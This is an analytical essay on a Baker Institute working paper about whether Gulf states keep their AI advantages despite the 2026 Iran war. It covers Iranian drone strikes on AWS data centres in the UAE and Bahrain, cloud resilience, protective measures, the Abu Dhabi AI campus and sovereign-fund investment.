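# The Baker Institute's Case That the Gulf States Keep Their Advantages in AI Despite the Iran War

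## The paper, the Gulf states and the war

*Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (2026), by Justin Alexander, is a working paper on six Arab monarchies' prospects in artificial intelligence. Rice University's Baker Institute for Public Policy, in Houston, published it about six weeks after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Alexander is a nonresident fellow at the institute's Edward P. Djerejian Center for the Middle East. He argues that the six states are still well placed in AI, although Iranian drones have hit data centres in their territory.

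The institute states on the front page that the paper has had no editorial review, that outside experts reviewed the material "wherever feasible", and that the views and any errors are Alexander's own. The Baker Institute has therefore taken no position on the argument. The only date printed on the paper is the year, but the PDF's web address includes 10 April 2026, which dates the paper to April. The Bahraini news site GDN Online had reported on it by 11 May.

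### The six states and what they want to build

Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Kuwait, Oman and Bahrain make up the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC). All six are highly centralised monarchies that rely on oil and gas revenue, and migrants do most of their private-sector work. Alexander finds substantial state-led AI programmes in only three places: Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Abu Dhabi, the emirate that is the UAE's financial centre. Each has a state-backed national AI company charged with building up the sector. Abu Dhabi has G42 and the investor MGX, Saudi Arabia has HUMAIN, and Qatar has Qai. Kuwait is about as rich as its peers but had no national AI strategy until 2024. The GCC has no common AI policy, and its members may end up competing with one another.

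They mostly want to build data centres, which are buildings full of networked computers with their own power supply and cooling. Older data centres store files and run websites and company software. Those built for AI hold large numbers of specialised chips, which are used for training and inference. Training builds an AI model by running enormous amounts of text or other data through the chips. Inference is running the finished model each time somebody asks it a question. Both use so much electricity that the industry usually measures computing capacity, or "compute", by the power it draws, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW) of 1,000 MW each. Alexander puts the current cost of one gigawatt of capacity at $10–20 billion or more.

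Countries compete for these buildings partly for the business and partly for the influence. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses a comparison in the Pax Silica Declaration, a US State Department initiative on AI and supply chains, which says that the last century ran on oil and steel and this one runs on compute and the minerals that feed it. Qatar and the UAE are among the ten signatories. In January, before the war, analysts at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS, 2026) expected that once Western firms depended on Gulf computing, the Gulf's rulers could ignore foreign demands to change their conduct, as they already do thanks to oil and gas. The Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI) also describes the aim as leverage. Alexander is more interested in whether non-democratic states can get such influence, and he addresses the worry about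 their holding it mainly in one paragraph of his conclusion.

The Gulf states have little data center capacity so far. Alexander cites a count by the Gulf Data Center Association of about 1 GW installed or under construction in the region at the end of 2024, most of it for ordinary cloud computing. For the United States, he cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of around 15 GW of AI compute at the start of 2026. The two figures measure different things a year apart, but the gap is too wide for those differences to explain. Planned capacity in the Gulf is much larger, with a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi and a Saudi target of 6.6 GW within a decade, so much of the argument about the region's place in AI concerns data centers that do not exist yet.

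### Seven enablers and a thesis

Alexander rests his case on seven conditions that he calls enablers:

1. Leadership: centralised monarchies can decide and build quickly, and the UAE appointed the world's first minister for AI in 2017.
2. Capital: the Gulf's sovereign wealth funds, state-owned investment funds built mainly from oil and gas revenue, manage over $5 trillion at a time when even the largest technology companies are borrowing to pay for data centres.
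3. Energy: domestic gas and some of the world's cheapest solar and wind projects keep the cost of electricity low, and new plants go up faster than in the United States.
4. Human capital: the Gulf states attract skilled foreigners and also train their own citizens in AI.
5. Geography: the region lies between Europe, Asia and Africa, on the route of submarine cables that carry about a fifth of the world's data.
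6. Business environment: taxes are low, foreigners can own companies outright in many sectors, and government bodies can share data more freely than in countries like the United States.
7. International relationships: the Gulf states have kept working ties with both Washington and Beijing, and since November 2025 they have had US licences to import Nvidia's high-end Blackwell chips.

He also claims that AI suits Gulf economies unusually well. In most countries, AI that replaces workers threatens voters' jobs, but in the Gulf it would often replace migrants, who could then be made to leave. The richer Gulf governments also have the money to compensate citizens who lose out. Oil companies and ministries can use AI to cut costs, and the world's data centres will raise demand for the energy the region sells. On this view, the Gulf would have more to gain and less to fear from using AI than most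 countries, even if it were not especially good at producing it.

Alexander concludes that the Gulf "remains well-positioned to become a major hub in a multipolar AI landscape", meaning one with several centres. He disputes the idea that the race between the United States and China is the only one worth watching, but he does not claim that the Gulf will overtake either country. He grants early on that companies from those two countries, such as Anthropic and DeepSeek, are well ahead in many ways.

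The abstract has a softer version of the thesis, that the region should remain a prominent actor in the sector. A country can stay prominent without expanding, but to become a major hub it has to build most of what it has announced. Alexander doesn't say how much capacity would make the Gulf a hub, or by what year, so the thesis is hard to disprove. His conclusion lists only six of the region's strengths, leaving out human capital without explanation.

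The thesis, though modest, went against the prevailing opinion at the time. According to the Middle East Institute, Washington reacted to the early March strikes on Amazon's data centres by judging the Gulf's AI plans a catastrophic strategic miscalculation. The proposed remedy was to move AI work to safer places.

### A February draft with a war section

Alexander finished a draft of the paper in late February 2026 and describes it as broadly optimistic. After the war began on 28 February, he added a final section on what the war changes, which takes up about four of the paper's roughly 25 pages. He also made small changes to the older text, such as adding a warning to the passage on state finances that the International Monetary Fund will have to revise its prewar forecasts.

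Most of the rest describes a region at peace. The business rankings are from 2025, as are most of the figures on migrating AI talent. One sentence on new overland cable routes still refers to improved stability in Syria and Iraq, though Iran has since fired on Iraq as well. Alexander acknowledges this in the first lines of the abstract, and a prewar inventory is reasonable to publish. But the paper's title uses the word "retain", and the evidence for the seven enablers shows only what the Gulf had in February. The case that it has kept those things rests almost entirely on the four added pages.

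Those pages come from the first weeks of the fighting. The latest attack Alexander dates was on 24 March. He does not mention the 7 April ceasefire and says only that the war may be over by the time the paper appears.

### The war from February to the end of November

The war was not over. It began with US and Israeli airstrikes on Iranian nuclear and military sites, which killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. His son Mojtaba succeeded him in March. Iran fired on Israel and on US bases and, within hours, on all six GCC states. There it aimed at energy plants and airports as well as military sites, and it soon hit data centres too. War on the Rocks' *What's Going On In Iran?* (2026), a running account of the conflict, explains that Iran chose these targets to extend the harm to countries that might press Washington to stop.

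Iran also attacked ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the waterway between Iran and Oman that carries much of the Gulf's oil and gas exports. Most commercial traffic stopped. By mid-April the fighting had killed at least 3,000 people in Iran and more than 2,100 in Lebanon, according to FOX 4's *Iran latest*. The toll in the Gulf Arab states was far lower, at more than a dozen, so the damage there was mainly economic.

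The ceasefire of 7 April, which Pakistan mediated, stopped the large-scale bombing without settling anything. On 13 April the US Navy began to blockade Iranian ports. In early May there were several days of clashes around the strait. On 25 May US forces struck missile sites in southern Iran and boats that were trying to lay mines. A military spokesman described these to Stars and Stripes (2026) as "self-defense strikes" under a ceasefire that still held.

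After heavier exchanges in early June, the United States and Iran reached a framework agreement, the closest they came to peace. Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk (2026) reported it on 15 June in *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz*. The agreement left the future of Iran's nuclear programme for later talks. On 17 June the two presidents signed a memorandum of understanding, under which both sides would halt military operations, the United States would lift its blockade, and Iran would let commercial ships through the strait free of charge for 60 days. The Straits Times' *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain* (2026) reported that tankers were sailing again the next day.

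The truce lasted just over three weeks. In early July Iran insisted that ships take a route close to its coast and attacked several that did not. The United States struck Iran in response, and Iran struck US military sites in Arab countries. Even if the deal had survived, shipping would have faced the obstacles that the Council on Foreign Relations' *Strait of Hormuz Traffic Faced a Long Road to Recovery* described on 8 July: transit fees, sea mines and billions of dollars' worth of damaged infrastructure. Two days later President Trump declared the ceasefire over. On 14 July he reimposed the blockade and threatened to strike power plants and bridges, while Iran said it had closed the strait again, according to The Straits Times' *Trump resumes Iran port blockade and threatens strikes on energy targets* (2026).

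The war has been smaller since August but has shown little sign of ending. Trump held off further strikes on 1 August and turned to economic pressure. Qatar kept mediating, and its prime minister was in Tehran on 27 August to press for open shipping, CP24 (2026) reported. A week later, Iran's regular army fired missiles and drones at US bases in Kuwait and the UAE, according to *Iran Update, September 3, 2026* (Sleiman, 2026).

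A second front has opened to the south-west. The Houthis, an Iran-aligned movement that rules much of Yemen, declared a blockade of Saudi shipping at the mouth of the Red Sea in July. By October they were repeatedly firing missiles and drones at Saudi airports, oil facilities and power infrastructure. This matters for the paper because Alexander thought two states, Saudi Arabia and Oman, might gain from having suffered fewer attacks.

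Accounts of traffic through the strait differ. Babel Street's *Iran Conflict Updates* (2026), a digest of reports by the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, reports that oil flows were approaching prewar levels in the second half of October, with US forces keeping the route open. War on the Rocks, last updated on 30 October, reports that commercial shipping was still far below its old level. Both may be right, since the first report covers oil and the second covers ships of every kind. Neither describes the strait as safe, and Bern's *Iran Update, November 8, 2026* (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards were still attacking vessels there. The following week, Iran attacked radar equipment at an air base in Bahrain with drones.

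On 30 November the US blockade was still in place, and Iranian officials were discussing whether to break it by force, according to Critical Threats' *Iran Update, November 30, 2026* (2026). The same day, the Houthis sent Saudi Arabia a peace proposal that fell short of Riyadh's demands. Neither conflict had been settled when December began, but there was no bombing on the scale of March.

Alexander wrote that the confidence of investors and migrants would depend above all on how the war ended, and that a credible agreement could restore it quickly. If Iran stayed unstable, or the United States and Israel seemed likely to bomb it again from time to time, the Gulf would face a lasting risk of attack and higher shipping and insurance costs. Nine months into the war, the one agreement the two sides signed has collapsed, and the Gulf's position is much closer to the second case than to the first.

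## The attacks on data centres and how to protect them

Data centres are easy targets. They are simple to recognise from the air, as Alexander points out, and an attacker can disable one without touching the computers, by damaging its power supply, cooling or cables. On 1 March, the second day of the war, an Iranian drone hit a site in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Alexander calls this the first military attack on a hyperscaler, one of the companies that run cloud data centres on the largest scale. He overstates when he also describes the strikes as the first on data centres of any kind, since Russia and Ukraine have treated data centres as targets from the start of their war, as Mohammed Soliman notes in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (2026).

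### From a power failure to a lost region

AWS divides its cloud into regions, and each region into availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres meant to keep the service running if one group fails. It has one region in the UAE, with three zones, and another in Bahrain.

The first hit came at about 4:30 in the afternoon, local time. AWS initially reported on its public status log that one zone had a power problem. About five hours later it explained that "objects" had struck the data centre and started a fire, and that firefighters had shut off the mains power and the generators. The other two zones kept working, though new servers took longer to start as customers moved across. Just before ten the next morning, AWS posted two alerts within three minutes of each other, saying it was investigating failures in a second UAE zone and in one of the zones in Bahrain.

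AWS did not mention drones until early on 3 March, Gulf time. It then reported that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that a nearby drone strike had damaged one in Bahrain. The strikes had damaged buildings and cut off power, and in some cases the water used to fight the fires had caused further damage.

With two of the UAE's three zones down, AWS's main storage service often failed when customers tried to save or retrieve files. Its database service was also failing, and customers could not start new servers in the region, even in the undamaged zone. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists disruption to banking, payments, ride sharing, food delivery and business software.

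AWS's advice became more urgent by the day. On 1 March it told customers to switch to another zone or, if they could, another region. On 2 March it told them to activate their disaster plans and restore their systems from backups elsewhere, ideally in Europe. By 3 March it strongly recommended that all customers with work running in the Middle East move it out at once, even if their systems had not failed.

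Alexander's account differs slightly from AWS's. He reports one direct hit, on a site in Dubai, and nearby strikes that disrupted a second Dubai site and the one in Bahrain. AWS reports two direct hits in the UAE and does not name a city. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), reports the same three damaged sites as AWS. Alexander also identifies the weapon in the first strike as a Shahed-136, an Iranian drone that explodes on impact. AWS's notices do not identify the weapon.

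Sources also disagree about the time of the first strike. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) puts it before dawn, probably from a misreading of AWS's log, which gives the time as 4:30 am US Pacific time. MEA Tech Watch's *AWS Units in Bahrain, UAE Face Connectivity Issues Says Report* (2026), citing Reuters, gives the equivalent Dubai time, 4:30 pm.

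AWS's forecasts of the recovery grew steadily worse:

| Date of notice | UAE | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Several hours | Not yet hit |
| 2 March | At least a day | At least a day |
| 30 April | Several months | Several months |
| 15 September | AWS cannot restore data held only in the first zone hit; work on the other two continues | AWS cannot restore data held only in this region; next update in early 2027 |

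Bahrain fared worse than the UAE because the attacks there continued. Alexander records another drone-related disruption on 24 March. AWS's public log did not list it as a new event, as W.Media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* noted at the time, but it appears in the records of AWS's customers. *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026), an incident log from the software company Kong, shows errors rising in the early hours of that day. At the start of April a second Bahrain zone failed, which brought down the whole region. Kong announced an indefinite outage on 2 April. Alexander's paper, dated eight days later, does not mention the region's failure.

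Most customers had left Bahrain during the month between the two failures, according to AWS. The database company MongoDB warned its customers that it could no longer move, change or back up anything they still had running there (*Impaired Cluster Operations*, 2026).

By 3 March AWS had restored some service in the UAE by using software to work around the damage, so customers could store and retrieve new files. But the region never returned to normal, and at the end of April AWS still considered it too unreliable for customers' applications. Reuters found it disrupted on 11 September, four days before AWS gave up on the data in the first zone. In its September notice, AWS also listed the third UAE zone as affected, though it had been working normally in March, and did not explain what had happened to it. In mid-November AWS still listed both regions as disrupted, with more than 100 services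 affected in each, including those that customers use to build and run AI models.

### Why one spare zone was not enough

AWS designs its storage service to survive the complete loss of one zone, and on 1 March it did. The loss of a second zone went beyond that design. If three zones share the work equally, losing one raises each remaining zone's share from a third to a half. Losing two leaves the last zone with all the work, three times its normal load.

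Attacks can also cause a service to fail in a data centre that was not hit. Databases that keep three copies of a record commonly require two of them to confirm any change, so that a single faulty copy cannot corrupt the rest. If attacks disable two copies, the third cannot confirm changes by itself, even if it is undamaged.

Engineers accept the limit because double failures ought to be very rare. Suppose that each of three zones is out of action 1% of the time, and that the failures have nothing to do with one another. The chance of finding two or more out of action at the same moment is

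3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%. That is less than three hours a year, compared with three and a half days for any single zone.

An air campaign makes the failures happen together. Suppose instead that the zones never fail in peacetime, that there is war 1% of the time, and that each zone is down half the time during a war. Each zone is then down only 0.5% of the time, half as much as before. But two or more of the three are down at once for half of the war, or 0.5% of the time overall, about 17 times as much as in the first case. The numbers are invented, but they show why the reliability of each building is a poor guide to the reliability of the region.

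Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, argues that the usual backup arrangements failed because several sites were damaged at the same time. Bahrain's two zones failed about a month apart, but the first was still down when the second failed. This suggests that the damage need not be simultaneous, because repairs that take months give an attacker that long to hit the next zone.

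### Iran's reasons and its targets

Iran said it attacked AWS because the US military runs AI systems for intelligence work on Amazon's cloud. Iranian media also threatened Google, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, IBM, Nvidia and Oracle, saying that American technology companies played the main part in choosing and tracking people to assassinate. The Revolutionary Guards then published a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE.

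The claim about the military has some basis. According to DeepLearning.AI, US forces use AWS to run the unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The forces have not disclosed whether the strikes affected them.

Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, argues more broadly that Gulf data centres have become dual-use, serving both civilian and military purposes, whatever their owners intended. The Gulf states chose American technology over Chinese, partly to get American chips. The United States then used commercial cloud services in its war on Iran, with Claude helping to assess intelligence and identify targets. On this view, Iran naturally concluded that the data centres were military targets, and a ceasefire does not change that.

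The weak point is that neither account shows that any military work ran in the buildings Iran hit. The magazine describes the same cloud hosting Gulf banks and processing targeting data, but AWS operates all over the world and has separate regions in the United States for government work. Under the law of war, a civilian building becomes a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction brings a definite military advantage. Soliman places a data centre that trains battlefield AI or handles military logistics in a grey area. One that runs payment and food delivery apps has a much stronger claim to protection.

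It is also unclear how much the military use mattered to Iran. Soliman believes the aim was economic, to make investors question whether the Gulf was stable enough to invest in. Iran's other targets fit this view. It also attacked airports and energy plants, and the companies it named as targets included Abu Dhabi's G42 and, according to Foreign Policy, the bank JPMorgan Chase. If Soliman is right, keeping military work out of Gulf data centres would not make them much safer.

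In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE, the 1 GW computing cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi, as a potential target. The video showed a map of the site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location had not been public, but two people confirmed to Reuters that the complex was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and has come under attack during the war. Alexander expected the campus to be built in or near KIZAD, an industrial zone, and does not mention the base. Being near the base is dangerous even if Iran never targets the campus, since AWS lost its first zone in Bahrain to a near miss.

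### Optimists, pessimists and their numbers

Yasir Atalan, of CSIS, was among the more pessimistic commentators. His April article for Foreign Policy, *Cheap Drones Complicate the Gulf's AI Boom* (2026), reposted by QOSHE, argues that nobody can treat Gulf data centres as ordinary commercial property any longer. He expects the Gulf's ambitions to survive the attacks because the money, energy and political will remain, but he also expects future AI deals to come with security guarantees, defence cooperation and tighter political conditions.

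A second article, Atalan's *The Gulf's AI Strategy Needs Resiliency*, predicts delays and more spreading of risk, but few outright cancellations. Atalan notes that AWS's physical security is mainly meant to keep out intruders and cannot stop a drone. His best evidence that customers are worried comes from India, where data centre companies received enquiries for up to 500 MW of capacity within a couple of weeks. That is half of what the Gulf had installed or under construction at the end of 2024. But an enquiry doesn't commit a customer to moving, and one customer may well have asked several companies about the same capacity, so the figure is better evidence that customers are alarmed than that they are leaving.

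Winston Ma, who teaches at New York University's law school, took the opposite view in the news outlet Semafor. He writes that the strikes on 1 March affected only three of the 233 data centres operating in the Gulf. Operators rerouted the work, and "the system absorbed the strike."

Three of 233 data centres is 1.3%, but a count of buildings is a poor measure of the service they provide, because it gives a small server hall the same weight as a site that supports an entire cloud zone. Hits on two buildings in the UAE brought down two-thirds of AWS's zones there. The count was also out of date within weeks, once the second zone in Bahrain failed.

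Ma is right that operators rerouted the work, but they sent much of it abroad. Amazon reported that many customers were already running their applications from other parts of the world, and it asked the rest to do the same. The global cloud absorbed the strike by taking business away from the Gulf, so its resilience is not a reason to build there.

Soliman reports that by 6 May Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles, of which 150 got through, and 5,208 drones, of which 253 did. Gulf defences had therefore stopped about 93% of the missiles and 95% of the drones. He concludes from this that defending AI data centres is "eminently feasible at present."

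Without this impressive interception record, the Gulf would have suffered far more damage. But the risk to a data centre depends more on how many missiles and drones get through than on the percentage intercepted. More than 400 got through, and AWS lost a cloud region to what seems to have been a handful of them. If an attacker sends 14 drones at one site and each has a 5% chance of reaching it, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. Better local defences would lower that chance, but the drones are cheap and the attacker can send more.

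Soliman also argues from history that industries can grow under threat, citing Ukraine's defence industry, South Korea's heavy industry and Taiwan's chip factories. Two of these comparisons are weak, because nobody was bombing South Korea or Taiwan while they built those industries. Ukraine was under fire, but its weapons makers had a customer that needed their products because of the war. A bank that wants reliable computing, by contrast, can buy it in Mumbai instead of the Gulf.

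### Air defence, burial and distance

Alexander suggests protecting data centres with air defences, building them underground and siting them farther from Iran. He accepts that protection will raise costs but gives no figures, and neither do Atalan and Soliman. Stargate UAE has a budget of $30 billion for 1 GW, so even a 1% increase would add $300 million.

Governments can put interceptors, guns and perhaps lasers around each cluster of data centres, or they can rely on the national air defence system that protects cities and military bases, Soliman explains. Defending a whole country usually costs more, and whatever gets through may hit a data centre. Defending individual sites costs less per site, but someone has to decide whether a 50 MW building deserves the same protection as a 5 GW cluster. Even a successful interception can do harm. Atalan reports that shrapnel from one in Dubai caused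 limited damage to an Oracle building.

Underground halls would protect the computers better than anything else on the list, and Alexander adds that they are easier to cool. But the electricity still has to come from outside, and nearly all of it turns into heat that has to be removed. Power lines, cooling equipment and cable connections would remain exposed at the surface, and these are the weaknesses Alexander identified. AWS's first zone went offline because firefighters cut the power, and a buried site would have much the same problem if its substation caught fire.

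Later events have undermined distance more than any other proposed remedy. Alexander's hopes for Saudi Arabia and Oman rested partly on their distance from Iran. He singled out Oxagon, a planned 1.5 GW site in north-western Saudi Arabia, as the best placed to avoid attack from either Iran or Yemen, but the Houthis have since begun a campaign against Saudi Arabia. Oxagon is a long way from Yemen, but nearer than the Israeli port of Eilat, which the Houthis have attacked many times since 2023. According to Atalan, AWS and Microsoft were considering moving work out of Oman as well as Dubai and Abu Dhabi, so they did not see Oman as a refuge. Sites on the Red Sea would also depend on cables that the war has put at risk.

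Alexander doesn't mention keeping backup copies elsewhere, the measure that helped AWS's customers most. Atalan wants Gulf states to back up one another's services and to hold reserve capacity in places such as India, Singapore and Turkey. This is cheap for ordinary data, though rules limit where some customers can keep theirs. It solves only part of the problem for AI, because a trained model is a set of files that can easily be copied abroad, but a spare gigawatt of the chips needed to run it costs as much as the first.

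Alexander also argues that protection may become a normal expense for the whole industry, because small drones, even in the hands of domestic terrorists, could threaten data centres anywhere. That would put the Gulf at less of a disadvantage. Some of this expense probably will become normal, but protecting a site in Abu Dhabi against a state that launched more than 5,000 drones in ten weeks costs far more than protecting one in Texas against a few people with small drones.

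### The Abu Dhabi campus

The UAE is now reconsidering its largest project, the UAE-US AI Campus, which was to put 5 GW of computing on a single 26-square-kilometre site in Abu Dhabi. The deal for the campus also gave the country access to advanced American chips. G42 leads the project, and Stargate UAE is its first phase.

On 11 September Reuters reported that the plan was changing. Its six anonymous sources included a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four of them expected the campus to become a network of data centres across the UAE. The first phase would go ahead at the current site, with some changes to protect it from air attack, and the rest would probably be built elsewhere. Since the first phase is 1 GW of the planned 5 GW, the new plan could move as much as four-fifths of the project.

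The protective measures under discussion include drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. Officials are also considering building some data centres underground and putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The UAE's mountains are in the north and north-east, partly in Ras Al Khaimah, the emirate closest to the Strait of Hormuz. Hosting military computing would also give Iran a stronger argument that the network is a military target than it had for AWS's sites.

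Alexander foresaw much of this in April, including the air defences and the underground halls. But he expected data centres to become safer by moving to other parts of the Gulf, and did not suggest splitting the Abu Dhabi campus between sites within the UAE. Soliman recommended something similar to that split in May, when he warned against concentrating gigawatts of capacity in one place.

Dispersing data centres limits how much a single strike can destroy, but it leaves more sites to defend. It also makes it harder to train large models, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and do so best when they are close together. Inference is much easier to divide between sites. Several sites within range of the same drones would still be vulnerable to a campaign against all of them. AWS had already spread its UAE region over three zones, and two of them went down within a day.

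G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that its details were under "continuous review" for security and resilience. It did not deny the reported changes, and both statements can be true if the first phase is on schedule and the later ones are being redrawn. Reuters could not establish how close the UAE was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect cost and timing. Some later coverage was less careful. The headline of Stan (2026), *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, presents the change as settled, although the article notes that nobody has confirmed it.

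The first 200 MW of the planned campus should show whether the UAE can finish a data centre in wartime. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the first phase would start up before the end of the year, and in September Reuters still reported that the 200 MW were due in 2026. It is unconfirmed whether they are running in December. They make up 4% of the campus, and their construction began before the war, so even if they start on time, it would still be unclear how much of the rest the UAE will build.

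## Money: sovereign funds and state budgets

Finishing the Abu Dhabi campus, on one site or several, will take far more money than the first 200 MW. Surplus capital is the second of Alexander's seven enablers. AI companies have to pay for chips, buildings and power supplies years before they know what the systems will earn. He cites a 2025 projection by the consultancy McKinsey that the world will need to spend $5.2 trillion on data centres for AI by 2030, as their capacity grows from about 44 GW to 156 GW. He equates this with about 1% of global GDP, which is right only as a yearly rate, since the whole sum is nearer 5% of one year's output.

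Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta planned to invest a combined $650 billion in 2026, more than four times what they spent in 2023. AI companies are borrowing heavily to keep up. JP Morgan expects $1.5 trillion of new corporate debt for AI over five years, and Morgan Stanley expects $800 billion from private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks).

Alexander thinks most governments are too deep in debt to contribute much. The Gulf states are unusual because they export capital. They have long earned more from oil and gas than they spend, and they invest the difference abroad. He calculates that $313 billion flowed out of the GCC in 2024, equal to 13% of its GDP. The GCC's sovereign wealth funds hold $5 trillion, nearly as much as McKinsey's estimate of the total cost.

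The comparison with indebted governments matters less than it seems because American AI companies raise most of their money from shareholders and lenders. The Gulf funds therefore compete much more with the bond market than with other governments. The argument holds only if companies prefer Gulf money or run short of other funding. Alexander has some evidence that they like Gulf money. In February 2026 the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, brought regional investors together with about 45 AI companies, and Silicon Valley firms reportedly praised the funds for deciding quickly and waiting patiently for returns. But those firms were QIA's guests, so they had an incentive to praise the funds.

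The totals also overstate the Gulf's power. Much of the $5 trillion is already in shares, property and companies, and some of the funds exist to save for future generations. The $313 billion includes money from private investors and banks as well as the funds. The amount the funds invest each year is a better guide. *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war* (Martin, 2026) reported in October that the consultancy Global SWF forecast $136 billion for 2026. That covers deals of every kind, and it is about a fifth of what the four American companies planned to spend. The Gulf funds can be among the largest outside investors in AI, but they can't pay for the build-out.

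### The cost of the announced capacity

The Gulf states can become a hub without paying for the whole global AI data center buildout. The two largest plans, Abu Dhabi's 5 GW and Saudi Arabia's 6.6 GW, total 11.6 GW, about 7% of the 156 GW that McKinsey expects in 2030. Their share that year would be at most this, because Saudi Arabia gave itself a decade from May 2025 and Abu Dhabi has set no date for most of its campus.

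The share depends heavily on which forecast is used. The asset manager Brookfield counts AI capacity more narrowly and expects 82 GW by 2034, close to the Saudi deadline. The two plans would be 14% of that. The region had about 1 GW at the end of 2024, which was at most about 2% of McKinsey's starting figure.

Stargate UAE's budget of $30 billion for one gigawatt is above Alexander's $10–20 billion, and McKinsey's projection implies an even higher price of about $46 billion per GW ($5.2 trillion divided by the 112 GW of growth). The table applies each price to the 11.6 GW.

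| Cost per GW | Cost of 11.6 GW | Share of the funds' $5 trillion | Compared with 2024 outflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $116 billion | 2% | 37% |
| $20 billion | $232 billion | 5% | 74% |
| $30 billion | $348 billion | 7% | 111% |
| $46 billion | about $540 billion | 11% | about 170% |

The range is probably so wide because some estimates leave out the chips, which make up most of the cost of an AI data centre. Damac, a Dubai property developer, has promised at least $20 billion for 2 GW of data centres in the United States, or $10 billion per GW. That is a plausible price for a landlord whose tenants supply their own computers. A national AI company that wants to own the chips will pay several times as much and have to replace them every few years.

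Even the highest estimate looks affordable if the owners spread it over ten years, at about $54 billion a year, or 17% of the outflows in 2024. But the $5 trillion belongs to six countries, and Kuwait's fund isn't expected to pay for Saudi Arabia's data centres. Foreign partners will cover part of the cost. Amazon and HUMAIN have announced a partnership worth more than $5 billion, and the data centre company AirTrunk has agreed to one worth $3 billion.

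Some of the announced sums are much too small to pay for the capacity linked to them. In December 2025 Qai and Brookfield formed a $20 billion joint venture in Qatar, from which Alexander infers "several GW of capacity". At the prices he gives, $20 billion buys one or two gigawatts, and at Stargate UAE's price it buys two-thirds of a gigawatt. In Saudi Arabia, the National Infrastructure Fund agreed in January to lend HUMAIN $1.2 billion towards its first 250 MW. Even at the lowest price, those 250 MW would cost $2.5 billion, so the loan covers less than half of that.

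### Stakes in the AI companies

The funds also invest in the companies that build AI models. They publish almost nothing about individual holdings, so Alexander relies on press releases and a few regulatory filings. He estimates that Gulf investors' combined holdings in the major AI firms are worth tens of billions of dollars.

Most of the early investments have gained a lot of value on paper. Abu Dhabi's MGX invested in OpenAI in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion, and by early 2026 OpenAI was raising money at $830 billion. Qatar, Oman and Abu Dhabi invested in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, at a valuation of $50 billion in November 2024. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026 at $250 billion. Saudi Arabia bought 1.2% of xAI for $3 billion just before the takeover, at the same $250 billion valuation. At least one investment has produced cash. Mubadala, another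 Abu Dhabi fund, and the American firm KKR bought CoolIT, which makes liquid cooling for data centres, in 2023. They sold it in 2026 for $4.75 billion and reported a return of 15 times their money.

This run of purchases began with Mubadala's stake in Anthropic, but Alexander's figures for it are inconsistent. He writes that in March 2024 the fund paid $500 million for 5.3% of the company, buying from the estate of the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. That price would value Anthropic at $9.4 billion, when investors were valuing it at around $18 billion. His footnote cites a CNBC headline that puts the estate's sale at $884 million. If all the buyers together acquired 5.3%, the company would be valued at $16.7 billion, which is much more believable, and Mubadala's $500 million would have bought about 3%.

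Alexander put Anthropic's share price early this year at about ten times what Mubadala paid, which would make the fund's original 3% stake worth $5 billion. Anthropic went public on 19 November and was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, the Associated Press reported. Three per cent of that is about $52 billion. Mubadala's share must be smaller now, because Anthropic has issued many new shares since 2024, and the fund may also have sold some. Its holding is probably worth far more than $5 billion but far less than $52 billion.

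Anthropic was slow to accept Gulf money. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had objected on ethical grounds to working on AI with non-democratic countries, but he changed his mind in 2025 and explained why in a memo to staff. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and wrote that "without it, it is substantially harder to stay on the frontier." QIA and MGX both later invested.

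The memo is stronger evidence for Alexander's argument than any of the fund totals, because Amodei admitted a need that conflicted with his stated principles. But that need may already have passed. Anthropic's public offering was worth about $81 billion, not far short of the sum Amodei had hoped to find in the Gulf. A company that can raise that much from the stock market doesn't depend on any one region's funds, at least while share prices are high. If the boom ends, patient state investors will be more welcome, and Alexander expects the Gulf funds to look for bargains, as they did when markets crashed in 2020.

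These stakes do little to make the Gulf an AI hub, because a share in Anthropic or OpenAI pays off just as well if the company runs all its computers in Texas. They work better as insurance, since they let the Gulf states profit from AI even if their own data centres don't succeed.

### Blocked exports and shrinking economies

The war threatens the oil and gas sales that produce the Gulf's surplus. Alexander reports that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz blocked about a third of Saudi Arabia's crude oil exports and all of Kuwait's. Iranian strikes also damaged a fifth of Qatar's capacity to produce liquefied natural gas (LNG), gas chilled into a liquid so that ships can carry it. He expects the repairs to take at least three years.

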